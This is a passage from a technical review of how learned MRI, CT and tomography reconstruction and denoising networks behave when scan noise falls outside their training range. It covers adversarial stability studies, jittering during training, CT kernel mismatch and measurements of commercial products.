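These remedies require changing how the network is built or trained. *Adaptive Denoising via GainTuning* (Mohan, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) instead introduced a method that takes an already trained network and adjusts it separately for each noisy image. The method changes only one multiplier, or gain, per channel, and the gains number about 0.1% of the network's parameters. Adjusting all the parameters often led to overfitting, where the network fits the noise in that one image.

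GainTuning has no clean image to compare with, so it must estimate its error from the noisy image alone. The version that worked best for Gaussian noise uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which Aali and colleagues also used to denoise their MRI training data.

The researchers tuned a DnCNN that had been trained on noise levels from 0 to 55. On 12 photographs with a noise level of 80, tuning raised the average PSNR from 18.48 dB to 24.57 dB. A network without bias terms reached 24.94 dB, and an ordinary network trained on noise levels from 0 to 100 reached 24.88 dB. Tuning also reduced the net bias, which is further evidence that the bias contributes to the failure.

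Training on a wider noise range did slightly better than GainTuning here, and it avoids a long calculation for every image. It is the simpler choice for a developer who can retrain.

This kind of adaptation has further problems with medical images. The risk estimate used here assumes independent noise in each pixel, but noise in a reconstructed CT image is correlated between neighbouring pixels. Because the network changes for every patient, the hospital would also be using a version it had not tested.

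The choice of error estimate also affects what the network can restore. One alternative adds artificial noise to the network's own first output and trains the network to recover that output. On electron microscope images of a nanoparticle, this failed to restore a pattern of atoms in the supporting material, probably because the first output had lost it. Another version, which predicts each pixel from its neighbours, did recover the atoms. With the first method, if a network had erased a lesion from its first output, the lesion would also be missing from the training target.

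### A sudden failure in impedance tomography

The tests so far concern denoising, where the input is already an image. *A Comparative Evaluation of Microimpedance Tomography Reconstruction Algorithms for in Vitro Imaging* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a full reconstruction. Electrical impedance tomography passes small currents between electrodes around a sample and computes a map of its conductivity from the resulting voltages. The team imaged zebrafish eggs using 16 electrodes in a ring 4 mm across.

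Their network maps the voltages directly to an image. They trained it on simulated data with an SNR of 33 dB, which matches the noisier end of what the device records. They compared it on 1,000 simulated samples with two conventional methods, total variation and a single Gauss–Newton step, which gives smooth images. At 33 dB and with one object in the ring, the network's mean squared error was about a quarter of either conventional method's.

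The network clearly outperformed the other two methods when the SNR was within about 8 dB of the training level. It still did better than they did down to an SNR of 20 dB, where the noise is about 4.5 times as strong as in training. Below 20 dB, its error jumped and it became the worst of the three. The Gauss–Newton method changed least. A network retrained at the lower SNR did much better, so the voltages still contained useful information that the original network had not extracted.

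Liu and colleagues did not examine the net bias, so the cause of this jump is unknown. Tests at only 33, 28 and 25 dB would have shown this network to be better than the conventional methods every time, with no sign of what happens below 20 dB.

### From photographs to scans

Most of the evidence for removing constants comes from photographs with Gaussian noise that is independent in each pixel and equally strong everywhere. In tests by Mohan and colleagues, though, constant-free networks trained on Gaussian noise also coped with uniformly distributed noise. Zhang and Guo built a simple scale-homogeneous network, trained it on Gaussian noise and tested it on two other kinds of noise, separately and mixed. On the mixture it reached 21.67 dB, while eight more elaborate networks scored between 16.57 and 21.19 dB. Those networks differ from it in many other ways, so scale homogeneity may not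 account for the whole gap.

Zhang and Guo also apply their argument to noise that varies across the image, as it does in CT and accelerated MRI, by replacing the single number $\lambda$ with a separate value for each pixel. Scale homogeneity doesn't justify this step, because it covers only multiplying the whole image by one number. The step may hold approximately where the noise level changes little across the area that the network averages over. Neither the argument nor this approximation covers a change of noise texture or a worst-case perturbation.

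Reconstruction also involves the forward model. When Mohan and colleagues trained networks to remove blur and noise together, those without bias terms worked at new noise levels as long as the blur stayed the same, but did no better than ordinary networks when the blur changed. By analogy, removing bias terms from an MRI network might help with a noisier scan but not with a different acceleration factor.

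Even when the method works as intended and PSNR falls smoothly, the image may not be good enough for diagnosis. In the table above, the network without bias terms still has a typical pixel error of about 20 at a noise level of 145. It keeps the error that low by averaging over larger areas and keeping fewer image components, so it could easily remove a small, faint lesion. The ordinary network does worse by every score, but the noise it leaves is visible.

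## The 2020 stability test of six networks and the replies

The failures described so far came from random noise. The best-known warning about learned reconstruction, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020), was based on tiny changes to a scan, chosen by a computer search to do the most damage to the reconstructed image. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods". Genzel and colleagues replied that ordinary networks can be as robust as a conventional method if their developers add noise during training.

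### Six networks and three tests

Antun and colleagues tested six published networks that differed in design, training data and sampling. One was MRI-VN, a variational network like the one in the knee experiments. The researchers searched for worst-case perturbations and checked whether small new details survived reconstruction and whether the image improved when the scanner collected more data. The details were card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", which stood in for features such as a small tumour.

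| Network | Trained for | Worst-case perturbation | Small added detail | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, 60% of samples | Severe, noise-like artefacts | Preserved | Cannot change its sampling |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI, 20% of samples | – | Heavily blurred | Worse image |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, 33% of samples | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15% of samples | Severe artefacts | Moderately degraded | No further gain |
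| Med 50 | CT of patients, 50 views | Clear artefacts, but more stable than the MRI networks | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT of drawn ellipses, 50 views | – | Lost completely | Steepest decline |

A dash means that the article describes no result for that test.

With Deep MRI, the smallest perturbation was invisible when added to the original image, yet it produced false structure that would be hard to dismiss as an error. The largest distorted the image so badly that a clinician would reject it, so the smallest was arguably more dangerous. AUTOMAP's output appeared to contain ordinary noise, and a heart symbol that the researchers had drawn in the brain gradually disappeared. Because noise is common in MRI, a radiologist might not suspect that the network had failed.

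Deep MRI and AUTOMAP preserved the added details best, but they were also among the most unstable under worst-case perturbations. Passing one of these tests is therefore not evidence that a network will pass another.

None of the three tests changes the amount or texture of the scanner's noise. Adding symbols changes the anatomy, adding samples changes how the scanner acquires the data, and only the worst-case perturbations resemble noise at all.

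### Worst-case perturbations and random noise

In the preprint version, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun and colleagues explain how the search works. It looks for an image change $r$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(A(x+r)) - x\|^2 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|r\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\beta$ sets the penalty on large changes. The search starts from a random $r$ and calculates how the error in the output depends on each pixel of $r$. It then moves $r$ a little in the direction that increases the error fastest, and repeats both steps many times. The search requires the complete network and the true image.

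Random noise is very unlikely to have the same effect as a worst-case perturbation, because a scan contains so many measurements. Suppose there are 10,000 measurements, and a network amplifies one particular pattern of changes across them 50 times. A worst-case perturbation consists entirely of that pattern, so it changes the output by 50 times its own size. Independent Gaussian noise of the same total size is spread over every possible pattern, and its component in this one is typically only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 1%, of its total size. That component therefore changes the output by about half the noise's total size. A component even half as large as the noise itself would be about 50 standard deviations from the mean.

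The estimate changes if the network amplifies many patterns. If it amplified 100, they would contain about 10% of the noise by size, and the output would change by five times the size of the noise. The danger from random noise therefore depends on how many harmful patterns there are, whereas a worst-case search looks for the most harmful one.

In their one experiment with random noise, Antun and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the smallest perturbation for Deep MRI. The noise was a quarter as large as the perturbation, and the artefact remained. They infer that harmful perturbations fill a small region around the one they found, so random noise has a non-zero probability of landing there. But because the experiment started with a harmful perturbation, it shows that a little added noise doesn't remove the artefact and doesn't show whether noise alone would ever cause it.

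The researchers acknowledge that this probability may be hard to estimate, and that large statistical tests might show that such artefacts are infrequent. They also expect real disturbances to combine ordinary noise with less random effects, such as patient movement or faulty equipment, and a calculation based on Gaussian noise alone would not account for these effects.

### The null-space argument

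Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, offer a mathematical explanation ("kernel" is another name for the null space). Suppose two images $x$ and $x'$ differ mainly in the null space, so that their measurements differ by at most a small number $\eta$. Suppose also that a network reconstructs both images with an error below $\eta$. Each output is then within $\eta$ of its image, so the two outputs are more than $\|x-x'\| - 2\eta$ apart, although the inputs are at most $\eta$ apart. Dividing one by the other shows that the network must amplify some small change in the measurements by at least

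$$\frac{\|x-x'\| - 2\eta}{\eta}$$

This amplification is a local Lipschitz value, a quantity that can also serve as a check on a single scan.

The scanner from earlier measures only the sum of two pixels, so the images (5, 5) and (9, 1.1) give readings of 10 and 10.1. These images are about 5.6 apart, so a network that reconstructs both exactly must change its output by about 5.6 when the reading changes by 0.1, an amplification of about 56. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives a minimum amplification of about 54. Making both pixels brighter by 0.05 also raises the reading by 0.1 but changes the image by only 0.07.

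If the scanner's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a patient whose true image is (5, 5) will often give a reading near 10.1. The network then returns roughly (9, 1.1), with a bright spot that isn't in the true image. Random noise is enough to cause the failure here because the scanner takes only one measurement, which contains all the noise.

A network could avoid the instability by returning the midpoint, (7, 3.05), for both readings, but it would then be wrong by 2.8 each time. The argument applies to any reconstruction method, learned or not.

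A stable network can also add false structure to an image. Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct one brain image with two drawings added to it, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse. The scan collected 20% of the samples. The thumb clearly affected the measurements, but the Mickey Mouse lay in the scan's null space, so adding it did not change them. When the researchers gave the network a scan of the same brain without the drawings, it added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb, because the measurements were the same with or without the Mickey Mouse. This kind of error does not require instability, so a stability test would not reveal it.

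This argument depends on whether images that matter in practice differ mainly in the null space. A 256 × 256 MRI image with a quarter of the samples has a null space of 49,152 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for pairs of images that differ this way, but its size alone doesn't show that two plausible knees or brains do. The argument doesn't apply to sparse conventional methods when the images and sampling meet known conditions which guarantee that clearly different images have clearly different measurements.

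### Random noise in the theory

Gottschling and colleagues also argue that instabilities and hallucinations "are not rare events", but their proofs do not establish this for scanner noise. For any random noise that can take every possible value, they prove only that the probability of failure is above zero, and it could still be far too small to matter. They show that failure is highly probable with certain Gaussian noise, but that noise has a small nonzero mean that points towards the harmful perturbation, whereas thermal noise in raw MRI data has zero mean.

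In one example, AUTOMAP produced severe artefacts when given Gaussian noise whose mean came from worst-case perturbations for a different image. In another, zero-mean Gaussian noise was enough to make a feature of the image disappear with Deep MRI, and the result still looked realistic. The Deep MRI example is more relevant to a hospital because it doesn't depend on a specially chosen mean. It shows that ordinary noise can cause such an error, but one image isn't enough to estimate how often.

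### Comparison with total variation

In Antun and colleagues' test, conventional methods reconstructed the perturbed scans well. But the researchers had searched only for perturbations that would harm the networks. Genzel and colleagues considered this unfair. For each method, including total variation, they searched separately for the perturbation that caused the largest error without exceeding a fixed size.

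They trained more than 25 networks on measurements with added noise. The table shows average results for 50 images of drawn ellipses, from simulated MRI scans with about 17% of the samples. The U-Net improves an initial conventional reconstruction, and the iterative network is an unrolled design. Noise is a percentage of the size of the measurements, and error is a percentage of the size of the image.

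| Method | Kind of noise | No noise | 1% noise | 3% noise | 8% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Gaussian | 0.44 | 1.18 | 2.64 | 5.52 |
| Total variation | Worst-case | 0.44 | 4.34 | 9.96 | 20.72 |
| U-Net | Gaussian | 2.94 | 2.95 | 3.07 | 3.72 |
| U-Net | Worst-case | 2.94 | 5.70 | 10.88 | 20.41 |
| Iterative network | Gaussian | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.50 |
| Iterative network | Worst-case | 1.45 | 4.21 | 9.37 | 18.98 |

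Total variation performs best without noise because it favors flat regions, and the ellipses in the images have nearly uniform shading. Under worst-case noise it does about as badly as the networks, even though Genzel and colleagues adjusted its regularization weight for every noise level. Deep learning methods are therefore not the only ones sensitive to worst-case perturbations.

Genzel and colleagues describe the gap between errors under random and worst-case noise as comparable for all methods. At 8% noise, the absolute gap is similar, about 15 percentage points for total variation and 16 for the iterative network. But the ratio is much larger for the network because it handles Gaussian noise so well. Its worst-case error is 7.6 times its Gaussian error, compared with 3.8 times for total variation. A good result with random noise is therefore a particularly poor guide to a network's worst-case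 error.

The networks did better on real knee images. Across 30 images, total variation's average error rose from 8.4% to 13.0% as worst-case noise increased from zero to 2.5%, while the iterative network's rose from 7.1% to 9.2%.

Total variation and the networks also made different kinds of errors. Total variation lost resolution and produced blocky steps and isolated points. The networks kept their images sharp but, at high worst-case noise, added false ellipses to the ellipse images and tiny vessel-like structures to the fat around the knee. The same amount of Gaussian noise did not have this effect on the knee reconstructions. A radiologist could mistake a false vessel for anatomy more easily than a blocky step, so two methods with the same error percentage can carry different clinical risks.

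Genzel and colleagues argue that the false ellipses came from the perturbation rather than a flaw in the network, because the search for the perturbation had in effect added real ellipse-like features to the measurements, which a faithful method should reconstruct. When they gave total variation the perturbation they had computed for the iterative network, it produced the same ellipses. Perturbations computed for total variation did not harm the networks.

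Both total variation and a network became more vulnerable and produced line-shaped artefacts when the researchers sampled k-space along the parallel lines of the original fastMRI challenge instead of radial lines. This fits the argument by Gottschling and colleagues, because vertical features of the image lie closer to the null space with parallel lines.

Stable reconstruction would not make automated diagnosis safe. Genzel and colleagues fed reconstructed images of handwritten digits to a digit-recognition network and searched for perturbations that would change its output. They found images that the network misclassified even though anyone could still read them as a 9. This happened with total variation as well as with learned reconstruction.

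### Adding noise during training

The same study suggests that training without noise causes some of the instability. Genzel and colleagues trained two copies of the iterative network to reconstruct 784-pixel images of digits from 300 simulated measurements. One copy trained on noiseless measurements. The other trained with fresh Gaussian noise added each time an example was used, a technique known as jittering. On a test digit, the error of the copy trained without noise rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise, an effect that jittering largely removed.

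They saw a similar difference in simulated CT with 60 views. At 1% worst-case noise, a U-Net trained without jittering amplified distortions that were almost invisible in the filtered back projection. Their examples with Poisson noise, which comes from counting photons, suggest the same difference. Ordinary noise also worsened results in the knee experiments, where a network trained on noise-free photographs did badly on fat-suppressed scans.

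The two-pixel scanner shows how jittering works. Suppose (5, 5) and (9, 1.1) are equally common in the training data, and the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading of exactly 10 could come from either image, with probabilities of about 62% and 38%. A network trained to minimize squared error returns the weighted average, about (6.5, 3.5). At a reading of 10.1 it returns about (7.5, 2.6). The output changes by 1.4 between the two readings instead of 5.6, so the amplification falls from 56 to about 14. But the network is wrong by 2.1 on noiseless readings of 10 and 10.1, which it could have reconstructed perfectly if trained without noise.

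The noise in real scans does not serve this purpose when developers create the network's input by deleting samples from a full scan. As Aali and colleagues pointed out, the reference image then contains the same noise. The input and reference agree exactly, so the measurements are effectively noiseless for training. Genzel and colleagues therefore suggest adding simulated noise to real measurements too.

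The 15% figure comes from a small experiment that tested one network design on an image of a single digit. The measurements were random combinations of pixels rather than MRI or CT data. The figure is therefore not a suitable safety limit for a scanner.

### Accuracy against stability

Gottschling and colleagues adapted an experiment by Genzel and colleagues to show the drawback of adding noise during training. They trained three copies of the iterative network on noiseless, slightly noisy and very noisy measurements, using about 17% of the MRI samples. The copy trained without noise was the most accurate on clean data and the least stable under worst-case noise. The copy trained on very noisy measurements was the least accurate and the most stable, and the copy trained on slightly noisy measurements was in between.

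A similar trade-off exists even when there is no null space. In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022) studied problems such as deblurring, where the measurements determine the image but some components are very weak. They call a method stable if noise adds less to the error than the size of the noise. Suppose the weakest component reaches the detector at 1% of its strength. Noise of size 1 can then produce or cancel the signal from an image component of size 100. Their theorem implies that, if every image is possible, a stable method must have an error of at least 49.5 on some noiseless image, which is about half the size of that component.

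Two extreme methods illustrate the trade-off. Exact inversion is perfect on noiseless data but multiplies noise in the weakest component by 100. A method that always returns the average of all images is unaffected by noise, but its output doesn't depend on the patient's data either. Real anatomy varies far less than the set of all possible images, so the limit for an actual scanner could be much less severe.

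Evangelista and colleagues also propose two ways to stabilize a network. Developers can train it to reproduce the output of a regularized conventional method instead of the true image, or put a stabilizing step in front of it. They report that both made networks more stable in deblurring tests while keeping good accuracy. The first is also useful where no true images exist, as is common in medicine, but the network then learns to reproduce the conventional method's errors.

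### Is instability unavoidable?

The results of Genzel and colleagues weaken the broad claim that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstructions. Using standard designs and a simple training technique, they found networks at least as robust as total variation in every setting. They did not include generative models, so the result doesn't automatically extend to diffusion priors.

Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier test had not been trained with noise. But according to Antun and colleagues, AUTOMAP was highly unstable even though its training data had white noise added to the measurements, so training without noise is not a complete explanation. Genzel and colleagues tested a related design, not AUTOMAP itself, so the disagreement remains unresolved. The amount of training noise, the design and the image resolution could all have contributed.

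The null-space argument still holds when a scan hardly distinguishes two images, because no training technique can then recover both reliably. Developers can choose whether the network produces a sharp image that may be wrong or a blurred compromise between the two. Jittering, which adds noise to the training measurements, moves it towards the compromise. More samples, or a better sampling pattern, would address the cause.

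Worst-case results are only indirect evidence of how a network will handle a scan outside its training noise range. A network that resists small worst-case perturbations around a clean scan may still fail at a noise level absent from its training data. Denoisers with bias terms broke down above their training range even though they had been trained on noisy images. Jittering can widen the range of noise a network can handle, but developers still have to choose the upper limit of that range, and a hospital needs to know that limit.

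## A CT denoiser tested across dose and reconstruction kernel

An upper limit on noise strength does not account for the noise's texture. CT is well suited to separating the two, because lowering the dose mainly makes the noise stronger, while switching the reconstruction kernel also changes its texture. Zeng and colleagues, a team led from the FDA, tested one denoising network under changes in dose, kernel and slice thickness.

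The network, REDCNN, cleans up one finished CT slice at a time. It has ten layers of small filters and more than 1.8 million weights. The training data came from the Low Dose CT Grand Challenge, a 2016 competition that supplied a full-dose scan and a simulated quarter-dose scan for each of ten patients. Each scan came with two kernels and two slice thicknesses. The smooth kernel halves the contrast of detail at 3.5 line pairs per centimetre, and the sharp one does so only at 5.6. Zeng and colleagues took 350 slices from seven patients, cut them into about 70,000 patches and trained the network to turn reduced-dose patches into full-dose ones. They changed one factor at a time:

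| Factor | Training sets compared | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Quarter dose only, or mixed doses | Smooth kernel, 3 mm slices |
| Kernel | Sharp or smooth | Mixed doses, 3 mm slices |
| Slice thickness | 1 mm or 3 mm | Mixed doses, smooth kernel |

### Blending two doses into many

The challenge data contain only two doses, so Zeng and colleagues made others by blending the full-dose image $x_f$ with the quarter-dose image $x_q$:

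$$x_d = x_f + \alpha\,(x_q - x_f)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the full-dose image, with $\alpha = 1$ it is the quarter-dose image, and larger values exaggerate the noise. For the mixed-dose training set they drew $\alpha$ at random between 0.5 and 1.2. If the noise in the two images is independent, with variances $\sigma^2$ and $4\sigma^2$, the blend has a variance of

$$\left((1-\alpha)^2 + 4\alpha^2\right)\sigma^2$$

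At $\alpha = 0.5$ this gives $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$ times the full-dose variance. Variance is inversely proportional to dose, so the blend corresponds to 1/1.25, or 80%, of full dose. At $\alpha = 1.2$ it gives $0.04 + 5.76 = 5.8$ times the variance, or 17% of full dose. Zeng and colleagues state these same limits.

However, the noise in these two images is not independent. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) explains on its page about the challenge that the organizers simulated the quarter-dose scans by adding Poisson noise to the full-dose projection data. The quarter-dose image therefore contains all the full-dose noise plus an extra part with a variance of $3\sigma^2$. Subtracting one image from the other leaves only the extra part, so the variance of the blend is

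$$(1 + 3\alpha^2)\,\sigma^2$$

*Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to simulate other doses from paired Mayo Clinic scans. With this formula, the limits become 1.75 and 5.32 times the full-dose variance, which correspond to about 57% and 19% of full dose.

The independent-noise formula must be wrong here, because it gives a blend with $\alpha = 0.2$ a variance of $0.8\sigma^2$, which would make the blend less noisy than the full-dose image. That could happen if the blend averaged two separate scans, but not if it only added noise to a single scan.

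The mixed training set therefore had about 1.3 to 2.3 times the full-dose noise, so an ordinary full-dose scan lies further outside the training range than the published figures suggest. Reaching 80% of full dose would have required an $\alpha$ of about 0.29. The test images labelled 80% were presumably blended the same way, and if so, they were also closer to 57% of full dose.

As in the MRI tests, noise that the input shares with the reference (here, the full-dose image) biases the scores. For a blend with $\alpha = 0.5$, the mean squared error before denoising is $0.75\sigma^2$. A perfectly clean image would have an error of $\sigma^2$ against the noisy reference, so perfect denoising would score worse than no denoising. Training has a similar problem, because networks trained on such pairs tend to inherit the noise left in the full-dose targets, as Yu, Bennett and colleagues (2026) point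 out in *Efficient Noise Context-Aware Representation for Low-Dose CT Denoising*.

### Dose matters less than kernel

On quarter-dose slices from a patient outside the training set, the quarter-dose and mixed-dose networks reduced the mean squared error by almost the same amount. The mixed-dose network did better than the quarter-dose network as the dose rose towards normal. Part of this advantage could come from the bias in the scoring.

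The resolution test does not have this flaw. Zeng and colleagues simulated a noiseless phantom containing disks whose contrast with the background ranged from 990 down to 35 Hounsfield units (HU, the standard CT scale), and measured the spatial frequency at which half the contrast remained. The mixed-dose network was slightly better at most contrasts, but the quarter-dose network lost much of its resolution at 35 HU, where the blur was worst. A noiseless image is an extreme case of an input cleaner than the training data. Scans of a real phantom gave the same ranking, but noise made disks below 100 HU too hard to measure, so only the simulation shows the drop at 35 HU.

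Slice thickness made no significant difference to the error, but a mismatched kernel increased it substantially. A smooth-kernel image came out much noisier from the network trained on sharp-kernel data than from the one trained on smooth-kernel data. A sharp-kernel image processed by the smooth-kernel network lost some small anatomical features and had an odd texture.

### High-frequency noise left in the image

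To find out where this texture came from, Zeng and colleagues simulated 50 noisy scans of a water phantom and measured the noise power spectrum before and after denoising, with frequency in cycles per pixel.

After the smooth-trained network processed the sharp-kernel images, the noise spectrum of its output rose again above about 0.5 cycles per pixel. In this range, it closely matched the spectrum of the original images in shape and height, so the network had left that noise almost unchanged. Scans of a real phantom showed the same rise.

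With the simulation's 0.664 mm pixels, 0.5 cycles per pixel is about 7.5 line pairs per centimetre. The smooth kernel keeps less than 10% of the contrast there and also suppresses noise at these frequencies, so the training images contained very little of this noise. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the network therefore did not learn to remove it. The frequency also explains why the noise left in the denoised images looked like a tiny checkerboard. Along a row or column, the highest possible frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel, where pixels alternate between light and dark. Only diagonal patterns can have a higher frequency.

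### Better detection despite the leftover noise

To test lesion detection, Zeng and colleagues simulated a phantom with four faint disks, ranging from 3 mm across at 14 HU to 10 mm across at 3 HU, at five doses between 30% and 100%. They used a model observer, an algorithm that stands in for a human reader, to distinguish patches with a disk from those without one. They scored it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

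Both networks improved detection of the larger disks, regardless of reconstruction kernel. On sharp-kernel images, the network trained on smooth-kernel images improved detection of the 7 mm and 10 mm disks much more than the matched network did. In the 2020 conference version, *Generalizability test of a deep learning-based CT image denoising method*, Zeng, Li and colleagues found that this mismatched pairing gave the best detection of all.

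The likely reason is that the disks have almost no high-frequency content. Even the 3 mm disk, about 4.5 pixels wide, has most of its signal below 0.22 cycles per pixel, while the leftover noise starts at about 0.5. The observer could ignore that noise, and the smooth-trained network had removed more of the noise at the lower frequencies, where the disks' signal is.

This is weak reassurance for a hospital. Denoising hardly changed detection of the 3 mm and 5 mm disks, whose AUC in the conference version was between 0.8 and 0.95 with or without it. The observer also didn't have to judge the shape or size of a lesion. Zeng and colleagues recommend adding those tasks because they depend on fine detail. A network could pass this test and still blur the edge of a small lesion in a patient.

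### Spectrum shape as a predictor

Zeng and colleagues propose that the network's performance depends on how closely the noise spectrum of a new scan resembles that of the training data. The network performed fairly well when the dose or slice thickness changed, which mostly affects the height of the spectrum within a slice, but badly when the kernel changed, which affects the spectrum's shape. If the hypothesis is right, developers could compare spectra to decide which scan settings need separate training data, and regulators could ask for fewer categories of test data.

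The evidence suggests that noise texture causes some of the error, but only one of the three factors, the kernel, changed the shape of the noise spectrum. A sharp kernel also makes the noise stronger and the anatomy crisper, and either could add to the error. The best support for texture as a cause is that the leftover noise is at frequencies missing from the training data. Results from one research network trained on seven patients also can't establish how commercial products behave.

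A check on noise magnitude alone would miss the kernel failure. Suppose a smooth-kernel scan at quarter dose has a noise standard deviation of 20 HU, and the sharp kernel doubles the noise at any dose. A full-dose scan with the sharp kernel would also have 20 HU, because quadrupling the dose halves the noise and the kernel doubles it. The check would pass this scan as a match for quarter-dose, smooth-kernel training data, even though much of its noise lies at frequencies that those data lack.

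A single spectrum for the whole image can also mislead. *LBW-NPS* (2026) points out that when a spectrum pools several regions, too little noise power in one can cancel an excess in another, so two pooled spectra can agree even though the local textures differ. In CT, both the strength and the texture of the noise normally vary across the image.

Yu and colleagues use this variation to guide the denoiser. They add simulated noise to the scan's projections and reconstruct the change to get an image of the noise alone. They use this image to estimate how noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, and the network adjusts its filters to that correlation in each region. They report better image fidelity with less computation on simulated and real data. The method needs the projections as well as the finished image, so a hospital couldn't apply it to stored images alone.

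### Field of view and slice thickness

Zeng and colleagues predicted that a large change in the field of view, which changes the pixel size, would also cause problems. Huber, Missert and colleagues (2021) had already tested this on a different CT denoiser in *Evaluating a Convolutional Neural Network Noise Reduction Method*. They trained it on ten examinations, all with a 275 mm field of view, a medium-smooth kernel and 3 mm slices. The six test examinations had fields of view from 100 to 450 mm, kernels from smooth to sharp and slices from 1 to 5 mm. On a 512 × 512 grid, the pixels would measure 0.54 mm in training and between 0.20 and 0.88 mm in the tests.

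In the table, the results are those of Huber and colleagues, and the grain follows from the pixel size and the kernel.

| Change from the training setting | Noise grain, measured in pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller field of view | Coarser | Less noise removed |
| Smoother kernel | Coarser | Less noise removed |
| Larger field of view | Finer | Resolution lost |
| Sharper kernel | Finer | Resolution lost |
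| Thinner slices | About the same | Resolution lost |
| Thicker slices | About the same | No effect |

The first four rows fit the hypothesis and also suggest which way the network errs. Noise coarser than the training noise may look too much like anatomy for the network to remove. With larger pixels, small anatomical details cover fewer pixels, perhaps as few as a speck of training noise did, so the network may remove them as noise.

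The blur in thinner slices is harder to explain by noise texture. Zeng and colleagues cite this study as finding no effect of slice thickness, but that holds only for thicker slices. If the noise in neighbouring slices is independent, a 1 mm slice has about 1.7 times the noise of a 3 mm slice but nearly the same texture, so stronger noise alone may be enough to blur the output of a narrowly trained network. Zeng and colleagues trained both of their thickness networks on mixed doses, which could be why those networks still worked when the thickness changed. A comparison of noise spectra should therefore include their height as well as their shape.

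### A similar pattern in optical tomography

Optical tomography sends near-infrared light through tissue and reconstructs how strongly each part absorbs and scatters it. In *Machine-learning-enhanced image reconstruction in optical tomography using the Monte Carlo method*, Kangasniemi, Mozumder and colleagues (2026) predict the measurements by simulating the random paths of photon packets. The simulation has its own random noise, which shrinks as the number of packets grows. Their unrolled network corrects the resulting errors in each of 20 Gauss–Newton steps.

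They trained it on data simulated with 100 million packets per light source, plus 0.5% Gaussian noise. For the noise tests, they either raised the Gaussian noise or simulated fewer packets. The table gives errors for one simulated target as a percentage of the true values. The first row is an average over 100 reconstructions.

| Test data | Absorption, learned | Absorption, conventional | Scattering, learned | Scattering, conventional |
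|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise as in training | 37.6 | 54.2 | 8.3 | 19.4 |
| 1% Gaussian noise | 40.7 | 51.4 | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| 5% Gaussian noise | 53.1 | 56.2 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| 1 million packets | 48.7 | 81.9 | 9.2 | 27.4 |
| 100,000 packets | 66.0 | 209.3 | 16.0 | 57.1 |

Kangasniemi and colleagues conclude that the method handles different noise levels but not noise whose statistics differ significantly from the training noise, as at 100,000 packets. The learned method still had a lower error than the conventional one in every row.

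The test does not isolate the statistics, though. Simulation noise falls with the square root of the number of packets, so cutting them from 100 million to 100,000 makes it about 32 times as strong, while the Gaussian noise rose at most tenfold. Kangasniemi and colleagues also gave the reconstruction algorithm the new Gaussian noise level each time, but its noise model did not include the extra noise from using fewer packets. A fairer comparison would match the total strength of the two kinds of noise and give the algorithm a correct model of each.

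## Two commercial CT reconstructions measured at twelve dose levels

Zeng and colleagues chose the training data for their CT denoiser, so they knew which scans fell outside its training range. A hospital that buys a reconstruction product rarely knows this, because vendors tend to describe training only in general terms. For example, *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans* (Schuppert, Rahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a Philips prototype that learned to turn simulated low-dose images into routine-dose ones, but doesn't give the range of doses. A hospital can still scan a test object at many doses and measure how the images change.

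Meier and colleagues measured two products at twelve dose levels. Canon's Precise IQ Engine (PIQE) reduces noise and is also meant to sharpen the image to the level of a scanner with detector elements half as wide. GE HealthCare's TrueFidelity reduces noise on the usual image grid. They scanned the American College of Radiology's CT accreditation phantom, which has inserts of bone-like Teflon, acrylic, polyethylene and air for measuring resolution, and a uniform section for measuring noise.

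The researchers scanned the phantom at twelve doses on each vendor's scanner, changing only the tube current. The volume CT dose index, a standard measure of scanner output in milligray (mGy), ranged from 0.7 to 20.0 on the Canon scanner and from 0.68 to 20.46 on the GE scanner. By the square-root rule, the noise at the lowest dose is a little over five times that at the highest. They reconstructed every scan with filtered back projection and with deep learning reconstruction at three strengths, using three Canon kernels and four GE kernels.

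### Measuring resolution, noise and grain

The task transfer function (TTF) describes resolution. To measure it, a physicist averages the brightness profile across the edge of an insert, which gives the edge spread function $\text{ESF}(r)$, where $r$ is the distance from the edge. The TTF is the Fourier transform of the slope of this profile, scaled to equal 1 at zero frequency:

$$\text{TTF}(f) = \frac{\left|\int \text{ESF}'(r)\,e^{-2\pi i f r}\,dr\right|}{\left|\int \text{ESF}'(r)\,dr\right|}$$

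The TTF of a sharper edge falls off at higher frequencies. Meier and colleagues report the frequencies at which the TTF falls to 50% and 10%. A learned method may preserve a bone edge but blur a faint one, so each insert needs its own TTF.

The noise magnitude ratio (NMR) compares the noise in the deep learning image with the noise in the filtered back projection of the same scan:

$$\text{NMR} = \sqrt{\frac{\int \text{NPS}_{\text{DL}}(f)\,df}{\int \text{NPS}_{\text{FBP}}(f)\,df}}$$

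An NMR of 0.5 means that deep learning halved the noise. The central frequency ratio (CFR) compares the grain of the same two images, using the central frequency (CF) of each noise power spectrum:

$$\text{CF} = \frac{\int f\,\text{NPS}(f)\,df}{\int \text{NPS}(f)\,df}, \qquad \text{CFR} = \frac{\text{CF}_{\text{DL}}}{\text{CF}_{\text{FBP}}}$$

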